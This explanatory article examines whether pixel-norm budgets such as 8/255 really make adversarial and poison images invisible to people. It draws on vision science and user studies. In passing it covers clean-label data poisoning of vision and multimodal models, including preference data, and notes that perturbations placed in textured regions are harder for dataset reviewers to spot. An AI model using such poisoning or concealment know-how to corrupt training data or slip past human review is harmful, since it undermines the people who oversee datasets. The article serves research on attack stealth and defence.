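# Can people see small image perturbations? Human perception and the limits of norm-bounded stealth

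## Perturbation budgets and the claim that people cannot see them

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a trained model makes a mistake on it. In an often-used example, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", although a person can still plainly see a panda. A poison image is a picture altered and placed in training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves afterwards. Papers on both usually set a small limit on how far the pixels may move from the original picture, and assume that nobody will notice a change within that limit. This assumption matters because a person who sees the alteration can discard the picture before it does any harm. But whether people notice a change depends on human eyesight and viewing conditions, which a limit on pixel values doesn't account for.

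The assumption remains common. *Phantasia* (2026), which describes an attack on models that take both pictures and text, holds that a cap on the largest pixel change "ensures visual imperceptibility". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces its subject with pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye. Such statements have had little support for some time. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured their attacks by pixel norms, the family of size measures explained below. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for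 Adversarial Example Research*, had already complained that the field takes the need for stealth for granted and uses norms as a proxy for perception. They added that the perturbations in then-recent work were usually large enough to see.

### How a budget limits the change

A computer typically stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three eight-bit whole numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Eight bits can hold 256 values, so each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the file can record). A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size for image models, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

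The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and its original, value by value. If the red value of some pixel goes from 120 to 126, the perturbation at that place is +6, or six levels. To limit the perturbation as a whole, a researcher needs one number for its size, and a norm supplies that number. Two norms dominate the literature. With zᵢ for the change to the i-th value, they are:

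L-infinity norm: ‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²), where d is the number of values in the picture.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that an attack under an L-infinity limit can alter every pixel, as long as no change exceeds the limit. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and it can stay small when an attack makes many small changes.

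The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that an experiment allows. Many programs rescale the stored values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm then means that no value may change by more than 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Other papers skip the rescaling, such as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which always states ε on the 0 to 255 scale. The same limit can therefore be written as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tests budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 over 255 and notes that at 1/255 each value can only fall by one level, stay the same or rise by one level.

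If all d values change by the full budget ε, the squares add up to d × ε², so the L2 norm is ε × √d. For the 224 by 224 picture, √150,528 is about 388, so a change of 8 levels everywhere has an L2 norm of about 3,104 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack can reach this figure because every value between 0 and 255 can move 8 levels in at least one direction.

| L-infinity budget | Largest change to one value | Share of the full range | Largest possible L2 norm (224 × 224, colour) |
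|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 level | 0.4% | 388 |
| 2/255 | 2 levels | 0.8% | 776 |
| 4/255 | 4 levels | 1.6% | 1,552 |
| 8/255 | 8 levels | 3.1% | 3,104 |
| 16/255 | 16 levels | 6.3% | 6,208 |

The calculation also runs backwards. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used an L2 budget of 2,400 as the largest in a study of what people can see. Dividing by 388 gives a root-mean-square change of about 6.2 levels per value. (The root mean square is an average that gives large changes extra weight.)

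That average can mislead because an L2 budget does not restrict where the change falls. With the budget of 2,400, an attacker could turn a square of 5 by 5 pixels from pure black to pure white. Seventy-five values would change by 255 each, giving an L2 norm of about 2,208, so the picture would be within budget with a white square on it. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, not how many values change. Changing one colour value in a corner by 8 levels and changing every value in the picture by 8 levels both give an L-infinity norm of 8, while the L2 norms are 8 and 3,104. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes this objection, arguing that for a human observer, the size of a perturbation depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change.

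An L2 budget is also hard to interpret without the image size and the scale of the pixel values. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels on a side, Laidlaw and colleagues set the L2 budget at 1 on the 0 to 1 scale. That equals 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, and over the 3,072 values in each image it allows a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 levels. The budgets of 1 and 2,400 look very different but permit average changes of similar size.

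The L-infinity limit originally came from the precision of image files and had little to do with eyesight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that because an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of a perturbation smaller than that. This is a good argument for changes below one level, but it does not justify a budget of 8/255, which is eight times as large. The reason usually offered for a budget of that size is that people cannot see the change.

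### Adversarial images and poison images

The two kinds of altered picture differ in when they do their work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model in use. An adversarial image belongs to the later stage: the model has finished learning, and the attacker alters what it receives. A poison image belongs to the earlier one. (Backdoor attacks need both, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and shows the same pattern to the finished model.)

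Poisoning suits an attacker who cannot alter the input when the model is used. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the camera's picture. The attacker could still put altered photographs on the web and wait for a program that gathers training data to collect them.

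Adversarial images and poison images differ in who might see the alteration. A suspicious person may never see an adversarial image. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or re-film the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers notice the changes and do not mind. A poison image has to get through any review of the dataset before training, and the reviewer would want to keep it out.

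Wrong labels are the easiest fault for a reviewer to catch. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), human experts who inspected poisoned datasets filtered out 91.67% of the samples whose only fault was a false label. In clean-label poisoning, a term that Shafahi and colleagues introduced, the label or caption correctly describes what a person sees in the picture. The attacker need not control the labelling, because an honest annotator will supply the label that the attack requires. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that take pictures and text, with a budget of 8/255, and claims that the results escape human inspection. However, a correct label does not guarantee that the image is free of visible noise. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that people still give the right label even under very heavy noise.

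Many clean-label attacks work by feature collision. A vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, can produce nearly the same list for two pictures that look nothing alike to a person. Shafahi and colleagues made pictures that people see as a dog but whose features nearly match those of one particular fish. The label "dog" looks correct to a person, but a model that learns to call such features "dog" will also call the fish a dog. In their easiest setting, with two classes and only the last layer of the network being trained, one poison image sufficed in all 1,099 trials. One image also sufficed when they capped the change at 2 levels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method, at 8/255, to the human-preference data that developers use to refine image generators. However, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning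 Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports that forcing the features together can leave obvious patterns of the target in the perturbation, which makes the attack less stealthy.

### Three tests behind the word "imperceptible"

Someone who calls an alteration imperceptible may mean that people cannot detect it in any one of three tests. In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees the original and altered pictures, together or in turn, and says whether they differ. In a single-image judgement, the person sees one picture without its original and says whether it has been altered. In a label check, the person only says whether the picture fits its label or caption.

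Some papers mix different tests of human perception. Shafahi and colleagues call their poison images "visually indistinguishable from the base instance", which is a claim about side-by-side comparison. They also want "an unsuspecting human observer" to think the picture is untampered, which is a single-image judgement, and they want an expert to find the label correct. Vassilev and colleagues combine two of the tests when they explain that a perturbation may be too small for a person to observe and that people still recognise the original class. Gilmer and colleagues separate indistinguishable perturbations, non-suspicious inputs and content-preserving perturbations. They prefer the word "indistinguishable" for the strictest case because it stresses the comparison with a starting picture.

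The tests can give different results for the same change. For example, a dim photograph of a dog might be 224 by 224 pixels, with every value between 40 and 215. Adding 40 to each value produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 40, five times the usual 8, and an L2 norm of about 15,500. The brighter picture fails a side-by-side comparison, because anyone who flips between the two versions sees the difference. It passes a label check, since it still shows a dog, and would probably pass a single-image judgement, because it looks like an ordinary photograph in better light. If each value is instead raised or lowered by 40 at random, both norms stay the same and the picture still passes the label check, but it is covered in coloured speckle, and a person can suspect that it has been altered without seeing the original.

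Someone who cannot tell an altered picture from its original side by side will not detect the change when viewing the altered picture alone under the same conditions. But people may miss a change without the original even if they can see it side by side, as the brightened dog shows. Experiments that show both versions can therefore support a claim that a change is invisible, but when participants do see a difference, the results don't establish whether a reviewer who saw only the altered picture would have noticed it.

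A dataset reviewer usually checks labels. An image from the web comes without an original for comparison, and the reviewer mostly decides whether the image matches its text. Shafahi and colleagues describe such a process, in which auditors label each example according to how it looks. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues could look back at the original, but the researchers concede that a real inspector may not have it. According to Duan and colleagues, audits of preference data may also look for plainly anomalous content, which means judging each image on its own.

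Papers often test stealth differently from how a reviewer checks images. *DPOison-VL* (2026) assesses visual stealth with four measures that all require the original image, including a root-mean-square error of about 0.019 on the 0 to 1 scale, or roughly 5 levels. It then has a language model, GPT-6-luna, judge whether the original and the poison image still mean the same. Duan and colleagues come closer to a reviewer's situation. They showed three annotators 120 pairs, each containing a poison image, without its original, and a deliberately inferior picture. The annotators preferred the poison image in 91.67% of pairs. In a separate audit they flagged 0.83% (one in 120) as anomalous, though individual annotators flagged as many as nine. Duan and colleagues call the study small.

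## What vision science predicts about faint changes in an image

Since the 1950s, vision scientists have measured how faint a pattern can be before people stop seeing it. Changing pixel values changes the light that leaves the screen, so researchers can use these measurements to estimate roughly whether people would see changes within a budget such as 8/255 before testing adversarial or poison images on viewers.

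The usual test pattern is a grating, a row of light and dark bars that shade smoothly into each other. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the observer's field of view (a thumbnail at arm's length covers very roughly a degree and a half). Coarse patterns have few cycles per degree and fine ones have many. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*, define the contrast of a grating from its luminance L, the amount of light it sends to the eye:

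contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (2 × L_mean)

The threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the bars. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency. With a field two degrees wide, Campbell and Robson found that sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Part of the loss at low frequencies came from the small field, which had room for only a few bars. When they widened the field to ten degrees, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially.

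### The contrast of an eight-level change

Suppose a picture has a plain mid-grey area with the value 128, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 lays bars over it that alternate between 120 and 136. A screen's light output is not proportional to the stored value. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, a value v produces (v/255)^2.2 of the maximum luminance:

value 120: (120/255)^2.2 = 0.190

value 136: (136/255)^2.2 = 0.251

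contrast: (0.251 − 0.190) / (0.251 + 0.190) ≈ 14%

Eight levels are 3.1% of the range of stored values, but the bars have a contrast of 14%. For small changes, the contrast is roughly 2.2 times the change divided by the background value. On the same grey, budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 16 levels therefore give contrasts of about 1.7%, 3.4%, 6.9% and 27%. A change of eight levels either way gives 27% around a dark background of 64 and 9% around a light background of 200.

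A contrast of 14% is strong for a pattern of medium fineness. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, tested gratings of 2 cycles per degree. Observers saw two exposures of a fifth of a second each and said which one contained the grating. The contrast they needed to answer correctly 79% of the time averaged 0.29% when the grating was six degrees wide and 0.50% when it was three-quarters of a degree wide. The attacker's bars have 27 to 47 times these threshold contrasts. Legge and Foley's screen was brighter than mid-grey on an ordinary monitor (perhaps 200 candelas per square metre against 44), and people are less sensitive in dimmer light. But if sensitivity fell with the square root of luminance over that range, as it does in dim light, thresholds would only double.

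Thresholds for coarse patterns are higher and depend more on the set-up. In *Effects of average-luminance surrounds on the visibility of sine-wave gratings*, McCann and Hall (1980) found sensitivities between 14 and 60 below 2 cycles per degree, depending on how much plain area of average brightness lay beside the grating. These sensitivities correspond to contrast thresholds between 7% and 1.7%, so a contrast of 14% is still two to eight times the threshold.

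One of Campbell and Robson's experiments can be used to estimate the threshold for fine detail. A grating with hard-edged bars is mathematically the sum of a smooth grating and fainter, finer ones. The strongest of these has three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude of the smooth grating. Observers could tell hard-edged bars from smooth ones only when this finer component reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, that took about 40 times the threshold contrast, so the threshold at 24 cycles per degree is about 13 (40/3) times the threshold at 8. A grating with 14% contrast at 24 cycles per degree is therefore visible only to someone whose threshold at 8 is below about 1%. Good observers may have thresholds that low, but the grating would be barely visible to them.

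A change of 8/255 can therefore exceed the eye's threshold. Even 1/255 allows a contrast three to six times Legge and Foley's thresholds. The limited precision of 8-bit displays also causes banding, which is visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, had to extend their 8-bit displays to an effective 10 bits to prevent it. *About the data set*, from the documentation of HDR-VDP, a program that predicts visible differences between images, notes that 8-bit files and screens cause visible banding in its test patterns, which are shown at ten times threshold. The precision of image files, from which the L-infinity limit originally came, is therefore a poor guide to what people can see. If people often miss perturbations of 8/255, it must be mostly because of the perturbations'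 fine grain and the picture underneath.

### Viewing distance, zoom and the screen

Whether a perturbation counts as fine depends on how large its pixels look. One degree of visual angle covers about 1/57 of the viewing distance, which is 10.5 mm at 60 cm. At that distance, a desktop monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide shows 42 pixels per degree. Since a cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel, the finest pattern the picture can contain has 21 cycles per degree. Moving the observer or enlarging the picture changes this number without changing the file.

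| Viewing conditions | Image pixels per degree | Finest possible pattern (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 460 pixels per inch, at 30 cm | 95 | 47 |
| Desktop monitor at 120 cm | 84 | 42 |
| Desktop monitor at 60 cm | 42 | 21 |
| The same, picture enlarged 2 times | 21 | 10 |
| The same, picture enlarged 4 times | 10 | 5 |

The phone in the table is at the limit of human vision. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, used a sliding display to vary resolution continuously and found that people stop benefiting from extra resolution in black-and-white patterns at 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. On the monitor, enlarging the picture four times brings alternation between neighbouring pixels to 5 cycles per degree, close to where Campbell and Robson found that sensitivity peaks. This assumes the software enlarges by repeating pixels,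 since smoothing would blur the noise. A reviewer who zooms in therefore has a much easier test than one who scrolls past the picture at its normal size.

Shrinking a picture weakens fine, random perturbations. A thumbnail at a quarter of the original width averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. If the perturbation raises or lowers each pixel by 8 levels at random, the changes mostly cancel, leaving a difference of about 2 levels. A smooth patch that raises a hundred neighboring pixels by 8 levels keeps its full strength.

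Lighting also affects sensitivity. Wuerger and colleagues found that sensitivity to grey patterns rises with background luminance up to 200 candelas per square metre and then declines sharply. Light reflected from the screen adds equally to the dark and bright bars, so a reflection a quarter as bright as the mid-grey would cut the 14% contrast to about 11%. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), which fits a single model to 18 sets of sensitivity measurements, reports that sensitivity also falls with age, with a surround of different brightness, and at short viewing distances where the eye focuses imperfectly. It falls with distance from the point where a person is looking too, and faster for fine detail than for coarse. Someone who glances at the middle of a large picture may therefore miss fine noise near its edge that they would see if they looked straight at it.

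### Masking

All the thresholds so far are for patterns on a plain background. Texture or edges in the same place can hide a faint pattern, an effect called masking. Legge and Foley measured it by adding a second grating, the mask, to both exposures of each trial and asking the observer which exposure also contained the faint signal. At high mask contrasts, the signal's threshold rose approximately as the mask's contrast to the power 0.62, so doubling the mask's contrast raised the threshold by about half. With a mask of the same frequency as the signal and 51.2% contrast, the threshold was about 4.5%, some 15 times its value on plain grey.

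Their explanation is that the visual system compresses strong signals. In their model, a detector's response grows steeply at low contrast and then only as contrast to the power 0.4, while the amount of random noise in the response stays constant. With their fitted constants, a 14% grating on plain grey raises a central detector's response by about 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. The same 14% added to a 51.2% mask raises it by about 3.4 standard deviations. Later models also divide each detector's response by the pooled activity of others. Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, fitted such a model to data on how one pattern masks another.

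However, 3.4 standard deviations is enough for reliable detection. The pattern's 14% contrast is about three times the masked threshold of 4.5%, and if the power law held up to a mask of 100% contrast, the threshold would reach only about 6.8%. A single grating therefore cannot hide an 8-level pattern of medium fineness, though a natural texture, which has many components, might mask more strongly. Masking matters most when the pattern is already hard to see. If the threshold for a fine pattern is 7% on plain grey, texture that doubles it is enough to hide the attacker's 14%.

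The mask must also be similar in scale to the signal. In wide fields, masking fell to half its maximum when the mask's spatial frequency was twice the signal's or about 0.6 times it. Fine leaves, for example, should therefore do little to hide a broad discoloured patch.

A very faint mask, with 0.4% contrast and the same frequency as the signal, instead made the signal about two and a half times easier to detect. In the wide fields, this benefit disappeared when the frequencies differed by half an octave. Slight texture in an image could therefore, in principle, reveal a perturbation that closely matches it.

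### Pooling over area

A weak pattern is easier to see when it covers a larger area. According to Baldwin and Meese, earlier experiments typically found that the threshold falls with the fourth root of the area. Researchers have often attributed this to chance, because a larger grating gives more detectors an opportunity to respond, and one response may be enough for a person to see it. Legge and Foley's results for two grating widths fit the rule well. The wide grating covered eight times the area of the narrow one, so the rule predicts that the thresholds would differ by a factor of 1.68, and they differed by 1.72. The benefit does not continue indefinitely, and in the *castleCSF* model of Ashraf and colleagues, people pool over smaller areas when the detail is finer.

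Under the fourth-root rule, an L-infinity budget understates the effect of spreading a perturbation out, and an L2 budget overstates it. If a pattern that covers a sixteenth of a picture is extended over the whole, its detection threshold halves. At the same strength per pixel, the L-infinity norm stays the same, but the pattern's strength relative to threshold doubles. To keep the L2 norm the same instead, the attacker must reduce the change at each pixel to a quarter, which halves the pattern's strength relative to threshold. In Legge and Foley's data, pooling largely vanished over strong masks, so the covered area should matter less in busy texture.

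### Colour

People see fine variation in brightness better than fine variation in colour alone, but measurements disagree on how much better. In the *castleCSF* paper, Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that red-green patterns of equal brightness disappear at about 12 cycles per degree. A 2024 preprint on the eye's resolution limit, by Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, puts the limit at 89 pixels per degree for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet, or about 44 and 26 cycles per degree. Part of the gap may come from method. The lower estimate is for red-green vision in isolation, whereas a pattern of equal brightness for an average observer can still vary slightly in brightness for a particular one. Ashraf and colleagues offer this explanation for a similar conflict among the data behind *castleCSF*.

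For image perturbations, the brightness that each colour channel contributes may matter more. In the common sRGB colour standard, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of grey, red 21% and blue 7%. The bars at 120 and 136 had 14% contrast because all three channels changed together. The luminance contrast falls to about 10% if only the green values alternate, and to about 1% if only the blue values do. The blue change is mainly a yellow-violet variation, which people are least sensitive to when it is fine. The green and blue changes have the same L2 norm, and both have an L-infinity norm of 8.

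### Why shuffling defeats a norm

A norm depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes, so rearranging the changes within the image does not affect it.

A plain mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels can be perturbed by adding vertical stripes 16 pixels wide that are alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker in all three channels. On the desktop monitor at 60 cm, the stripes have a frequency of about 1.3 cycles per degree and a contrast of 14%, which is well above the highest of McCann and Hall's thresholds. If the same lighter and darker pixels are instead scattered at random over the picture, every value still differs from the original by 8 levels, so the L-infinity norm is still 8 and the L2 norm is still 3,104. But within a block of 16 by 16 pixels the scattered changes nearly cancel, leaving an average change of about half a level, or less than 1% contrast. Fine speckle replaces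 the coarse pattern, and much of it is at frequencies where people see poorly.

Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system has separate channels, each responsive to a limited range of frequencies, and that a component of a complex pattern becomes visible roughly when it reaches its own threshold. This explains why stripes are much easier to see than random speckle with the same total contrast, because stripes put most of that contrast into one channel while speckle spreads it across all of them. Speckle may still be visible on a plain background, particularly under zoom, but it is much closer to the threshold.

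A norm also fails to account for masking. It is computed from the perturbation alone, so its value is the same whether the image shows fog or gravel, and regardless of the screen or viewing distance. No choice of ε can fix this, because perturbations within the same ε can differ greatly in visibility depending on their arrangement and the background.

### Predictions for experiments

With the budget fixed, people should detect a perturbation more easily in sky, skin and flat colour than in foliage. The gratings suggest how large the difference could be. A 14% pattern at 2 cycles per degree is 47 times the threshold on plain grey, but about 3 times the threshold over a strong mask. Attackers can use this difference by moving a perturbation into textured areas. The difference also fits the artefacts that artists report on flat-coloured art after using Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to hinder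 imitation by image generators. Texture should hide a perturbation less well when the perturbation is much coarser than the texture.

A perturbation that forms smooth blobs or long edges should be easier to see than fine noise of the same norm, but the difference depends on viewing conditions. At normal size or from further away, the blobs should be much more visible than the noise, and in a thumbnail they may be all that is visible. Enlarging the picture should narrow the gap by bringing the noise into the range that people see best. Strong enlargement could even reverse the difference, because a very broad, soft blob may then be too coarse to see well. An experiment that reports a detection rate for 8/255 without the image size, screen and viewing distance leaves out much of what determined the result.

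### From trained observers to reviewers

Contrast thresholds come from people who know what they are looking for. Legge and Foley had three observers, all practised with the method and the patterns. Campbell and Robson tested themselves. ModelFest, a shared set of thresholds for calibrating models of vision, is broader, with 16 observers and 43 patterns. Watson and Ahumada (2005) used it to build the model in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*. But the ModelFest procedure gave observers feedback, and corner marks showed them where each pattern would appear. Wuerger and colleagues included observers who did not know the purpose of the study and let everyone look for as long as they liked, but the observers still knew that one of four positions contained a striped patch.

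Such tasks resemble a side-by-side comparison under ideal conditions. Legge and Foley's observers saw the mask with and without the signal less than a second apart. A dataset reviewer judging a single image has no clean version to compare it with and doesn't know what form an alteration would take. Most reviewers should therefore do worse than the thresholds imply. The theory doesn't predict how much worse, or whether a reviewer who sees faint speckle will suspect tampering or attribute it to the camera or file compression.

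Ashraf and colleagues note in the *castleCSF* paper that contrast sensitivity describes performance only for a limited class of artificial patterns, although models of more complex images build on it. Watson and Solomon likewise fitted their masking model to simple striped patterns, not photographs. The predictions about texture and grain still seem right in direction, but we can't assume that the figure of 47 times against 3 applies to sky and leaves.

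Sensitivity also varies from person to person. Among the ModelFest observers, thresholds for the same pattern had a standard deviation of 3.7 decibels, a factor of about 1.5. If a typical observer needs 14% contrast to see a perturbation, about one in six would see it at 9%, assuming a normal distribution. To get past several reviewers, an attacker has to stay below the threshold of the most sensitive one.

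## Experiments that test whether pixel norms measure visibility

Vision science predicts that perturbations with the same norm can differ greatly in visibility. Two studies tested this on members of the public, using pictures altered as in attack papers. Sen and colleagues measured how large a change had to be before people noticed it in a side-by-side comparison with the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people what altered pictures showed. These tasks test different meanings of "imperceptible", because people can notice a change and still recognize what a picture shows.

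### One norm and one threshold per picture

Sen and colleagues restated the usual assumption as a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. The hypothesis is that a single norm works for all pictures, and that each picture has its own threshold r in that norm. If it is true, a typical observer sees a difference from the original exactly when the perturbation's norm is at least r. Letting the threshold differ between pictures is more lenient than attack papers, which usually apply one budget to every picture.

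The hypothesis covers the whole family of p-norms:

‖z‖ₚ = (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … + |z_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the L2 norm. As p grows, the largest change counts for more and more, and the limit is the L-infinity norm. (The "0-norm" simply counts the values that changed.)

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer reports seeing. If the hypothesis is true, every just-noticeable change to a picture has the same size in the correct norm, whatever the kind of change. A researcher can therefore test a norm without knowing r by finding the just-noticeable difference for two kinds of change and checking whether they are the same size in that norm.

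That would still mean testing each p separately. Sen and colleagues got round this with perturbations that move a chosen set of s values by exactly a levels each and leave the rest alone. The norm is then

‖z‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p)

When two such perturbations change the same number of values, their norms are equal for every p exactly when a is equal. Suppose people start to notice one at 37 levels and the other at 62. The second then has 1.7 times the norm of the first when people notice it, whichever p is used. A threshold between those two norms would pass visible versions of the first or reject invisible versions of the second.

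### Increasing a change until people notice it

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 color values. Sen and colleagues changed each photograph in ten ways. Eight changes moved a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising those below 128 and lowering the others. The sets ranged from a single red value to the whole picture. The other two came from standard attacks on the image classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value up or down by the same amount, and projected gradient descent (PGD) builds up its perturbation over many small steps.

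Participants started from the original image and pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change and another to weaken it. They submitted the picture as soon as they noticed a difference. They had to remember the original, but could return to it at any time. For the eight designed changes, they could go up to 128 levels and give up if they still saw no difference.

The researchers recruited 68 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at the twentieth step. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to submit between steps 18 and 22 in all four, which left 42 people. The table gives the reported median thresholds for the cat and the panda. The FGSM figure comes from a later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are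 Far from Human Perception*, by Sen, Zhu and colleagues.

| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Median threshold (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | Red values scattered at random | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Central patch, 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | Central patch, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Red values scattered at random | 288 | 57.5 |
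| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Central patch, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | FGSM attack | Nearly all | About 4 |

The first two rows refute the hypothesis for every norm. Both changes affect 288 values, yet people noticed the scattered changes only at 62 levels and those around the eyes at 37. Such a difference would very rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.00001). Sen and colleagues had expected the difference because people look at eyes. The eye pixels also lie close together, which may have helped, but the hypothesis fails whatever the reason. In a second case, the panda, people noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels at about half the level they needed for the same number of values in red alone.

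The thresholds for the two patches on the cat, 35 and 12 levels, rule out only the L-infinity norm, which predicts equal thresholds. Any norm with finite p predicts a lower threshold for the larger patch, and a p of about 4.4 would fit this pair exactly. That is close to p = 4, which corresponds to the fourth-root rule from vision science.

On the panda, however, people noticed the large patch at 6 levels but the change to the whole picture only at 9.5. No norm predicts that a change becomes harder to see when it alters more values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the patch stood out against the black and white fur.

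The comparison between the last two rows is the most relevant to attacks. FGSM and the whole-picture change both move almost every value by the same amount, so at equal levels their norms are almost equal for every p. But the median participant noticed FGSM at about 4 levels and the whole-picture change at 9.5. This is likely because the whole-picture change raises dark values and lowers light ones, which mostly flattens the picture's contrast, whereas FGSM produces speckle. The gap was similar for the macaw picture, where the median L2 norm at threshold was 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the whole-picture change, or root-mean-square changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels.

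So people who could compare with the original noticed both standard attacks well within the common budget of 8/255, at least on these photographs of a panda and a macaw. The fine grain of the perturbations did not hide them here, though vision researchers had not established whether it would at that budget.

### Other measures of distance

Sen and colleagues also tried three alternatives to pixel norms. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a distribution and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. The third measure is the distance between the pictures' features in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. A good measure of visibility should have placed all the just-noticeably different pictures at the same distance from the original, but none of the three did.

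Distance in network features also failed to measure visibility consistently. On the macaw, the median feature distance at threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. The PGD attack works by disturbing what Inception V3 computes, so it's unsurprising that the features changed a lot before people saw anything.

In the later version, Sen and colleagues score each measure by finding the median threshold for each kind of change and dividing the largest median by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1.

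| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 norm | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity norm | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The 3-norm was best for the macaw and the cat, and the L-infinity norm was best for the panda. The original paper instead judged the norms by the spread of all the participants' thresholds. None fitted well by that criterion, but the 3-norm was the best overall.

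The enormous ratios need some care because they depend on changes to a single red value, which no ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255 resembles. About half of the participants never noticed those changes, and the table excludes everyone who gave up. For the panda, the ratios in the 1-norm, L2 norm and 3-norm all compare the whole-picture change with a change to a single red value, noticed at about 35 levels. Across only the five panda changes in the earlier table, the thresholds span a factor of about 3.3 in the 3-norm, 9 in the L2 norm and 14 in the L-infinity norm. For those changes, the 3-norm is a tolerable rough guide, and the L-infinity norm, which most attack papers use, is the worst of the three.

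Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, had already shown that no choice of p can solve the problem. They added noise to a photograph, then rearranged the pixels of the clean and noisy versions in the same way, so that the clean version changed smoothly in brightness. This made the noise look much worse, but every p-norm of the noise stayed the same. They also noted that people defended squared error by saying "everyone else uses it". Sen and colleagues' survey found the same habit in attack papers.

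### Equal norms and different labels

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. In their view, a pair can look alike despite a large norm or look different despite a small one.

Earlier work had already shown that a perturbation doesn't need a small norm to be hard to see. Turning or shifting a picture slightly hardly alters its appearance but changes almost every pixel value. In two examples with 32 by 32 pixel images, this changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, and some value changed by at least 87% of the full range. A defence that covers only perturbations with small norms will therefore miss such attacks.

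To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw adversarial images made to fool only a neural network, and a third saw pictures with perturbations of about the same norm, made to mislead people as well. The researchers ran the experiment separately for three norms. For the 0-norm, they used handwritten digits and edited the third group's pictures by hand. For the other two, they used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and steered the attack towards high structural similarity for the second group and low similarity for the third.

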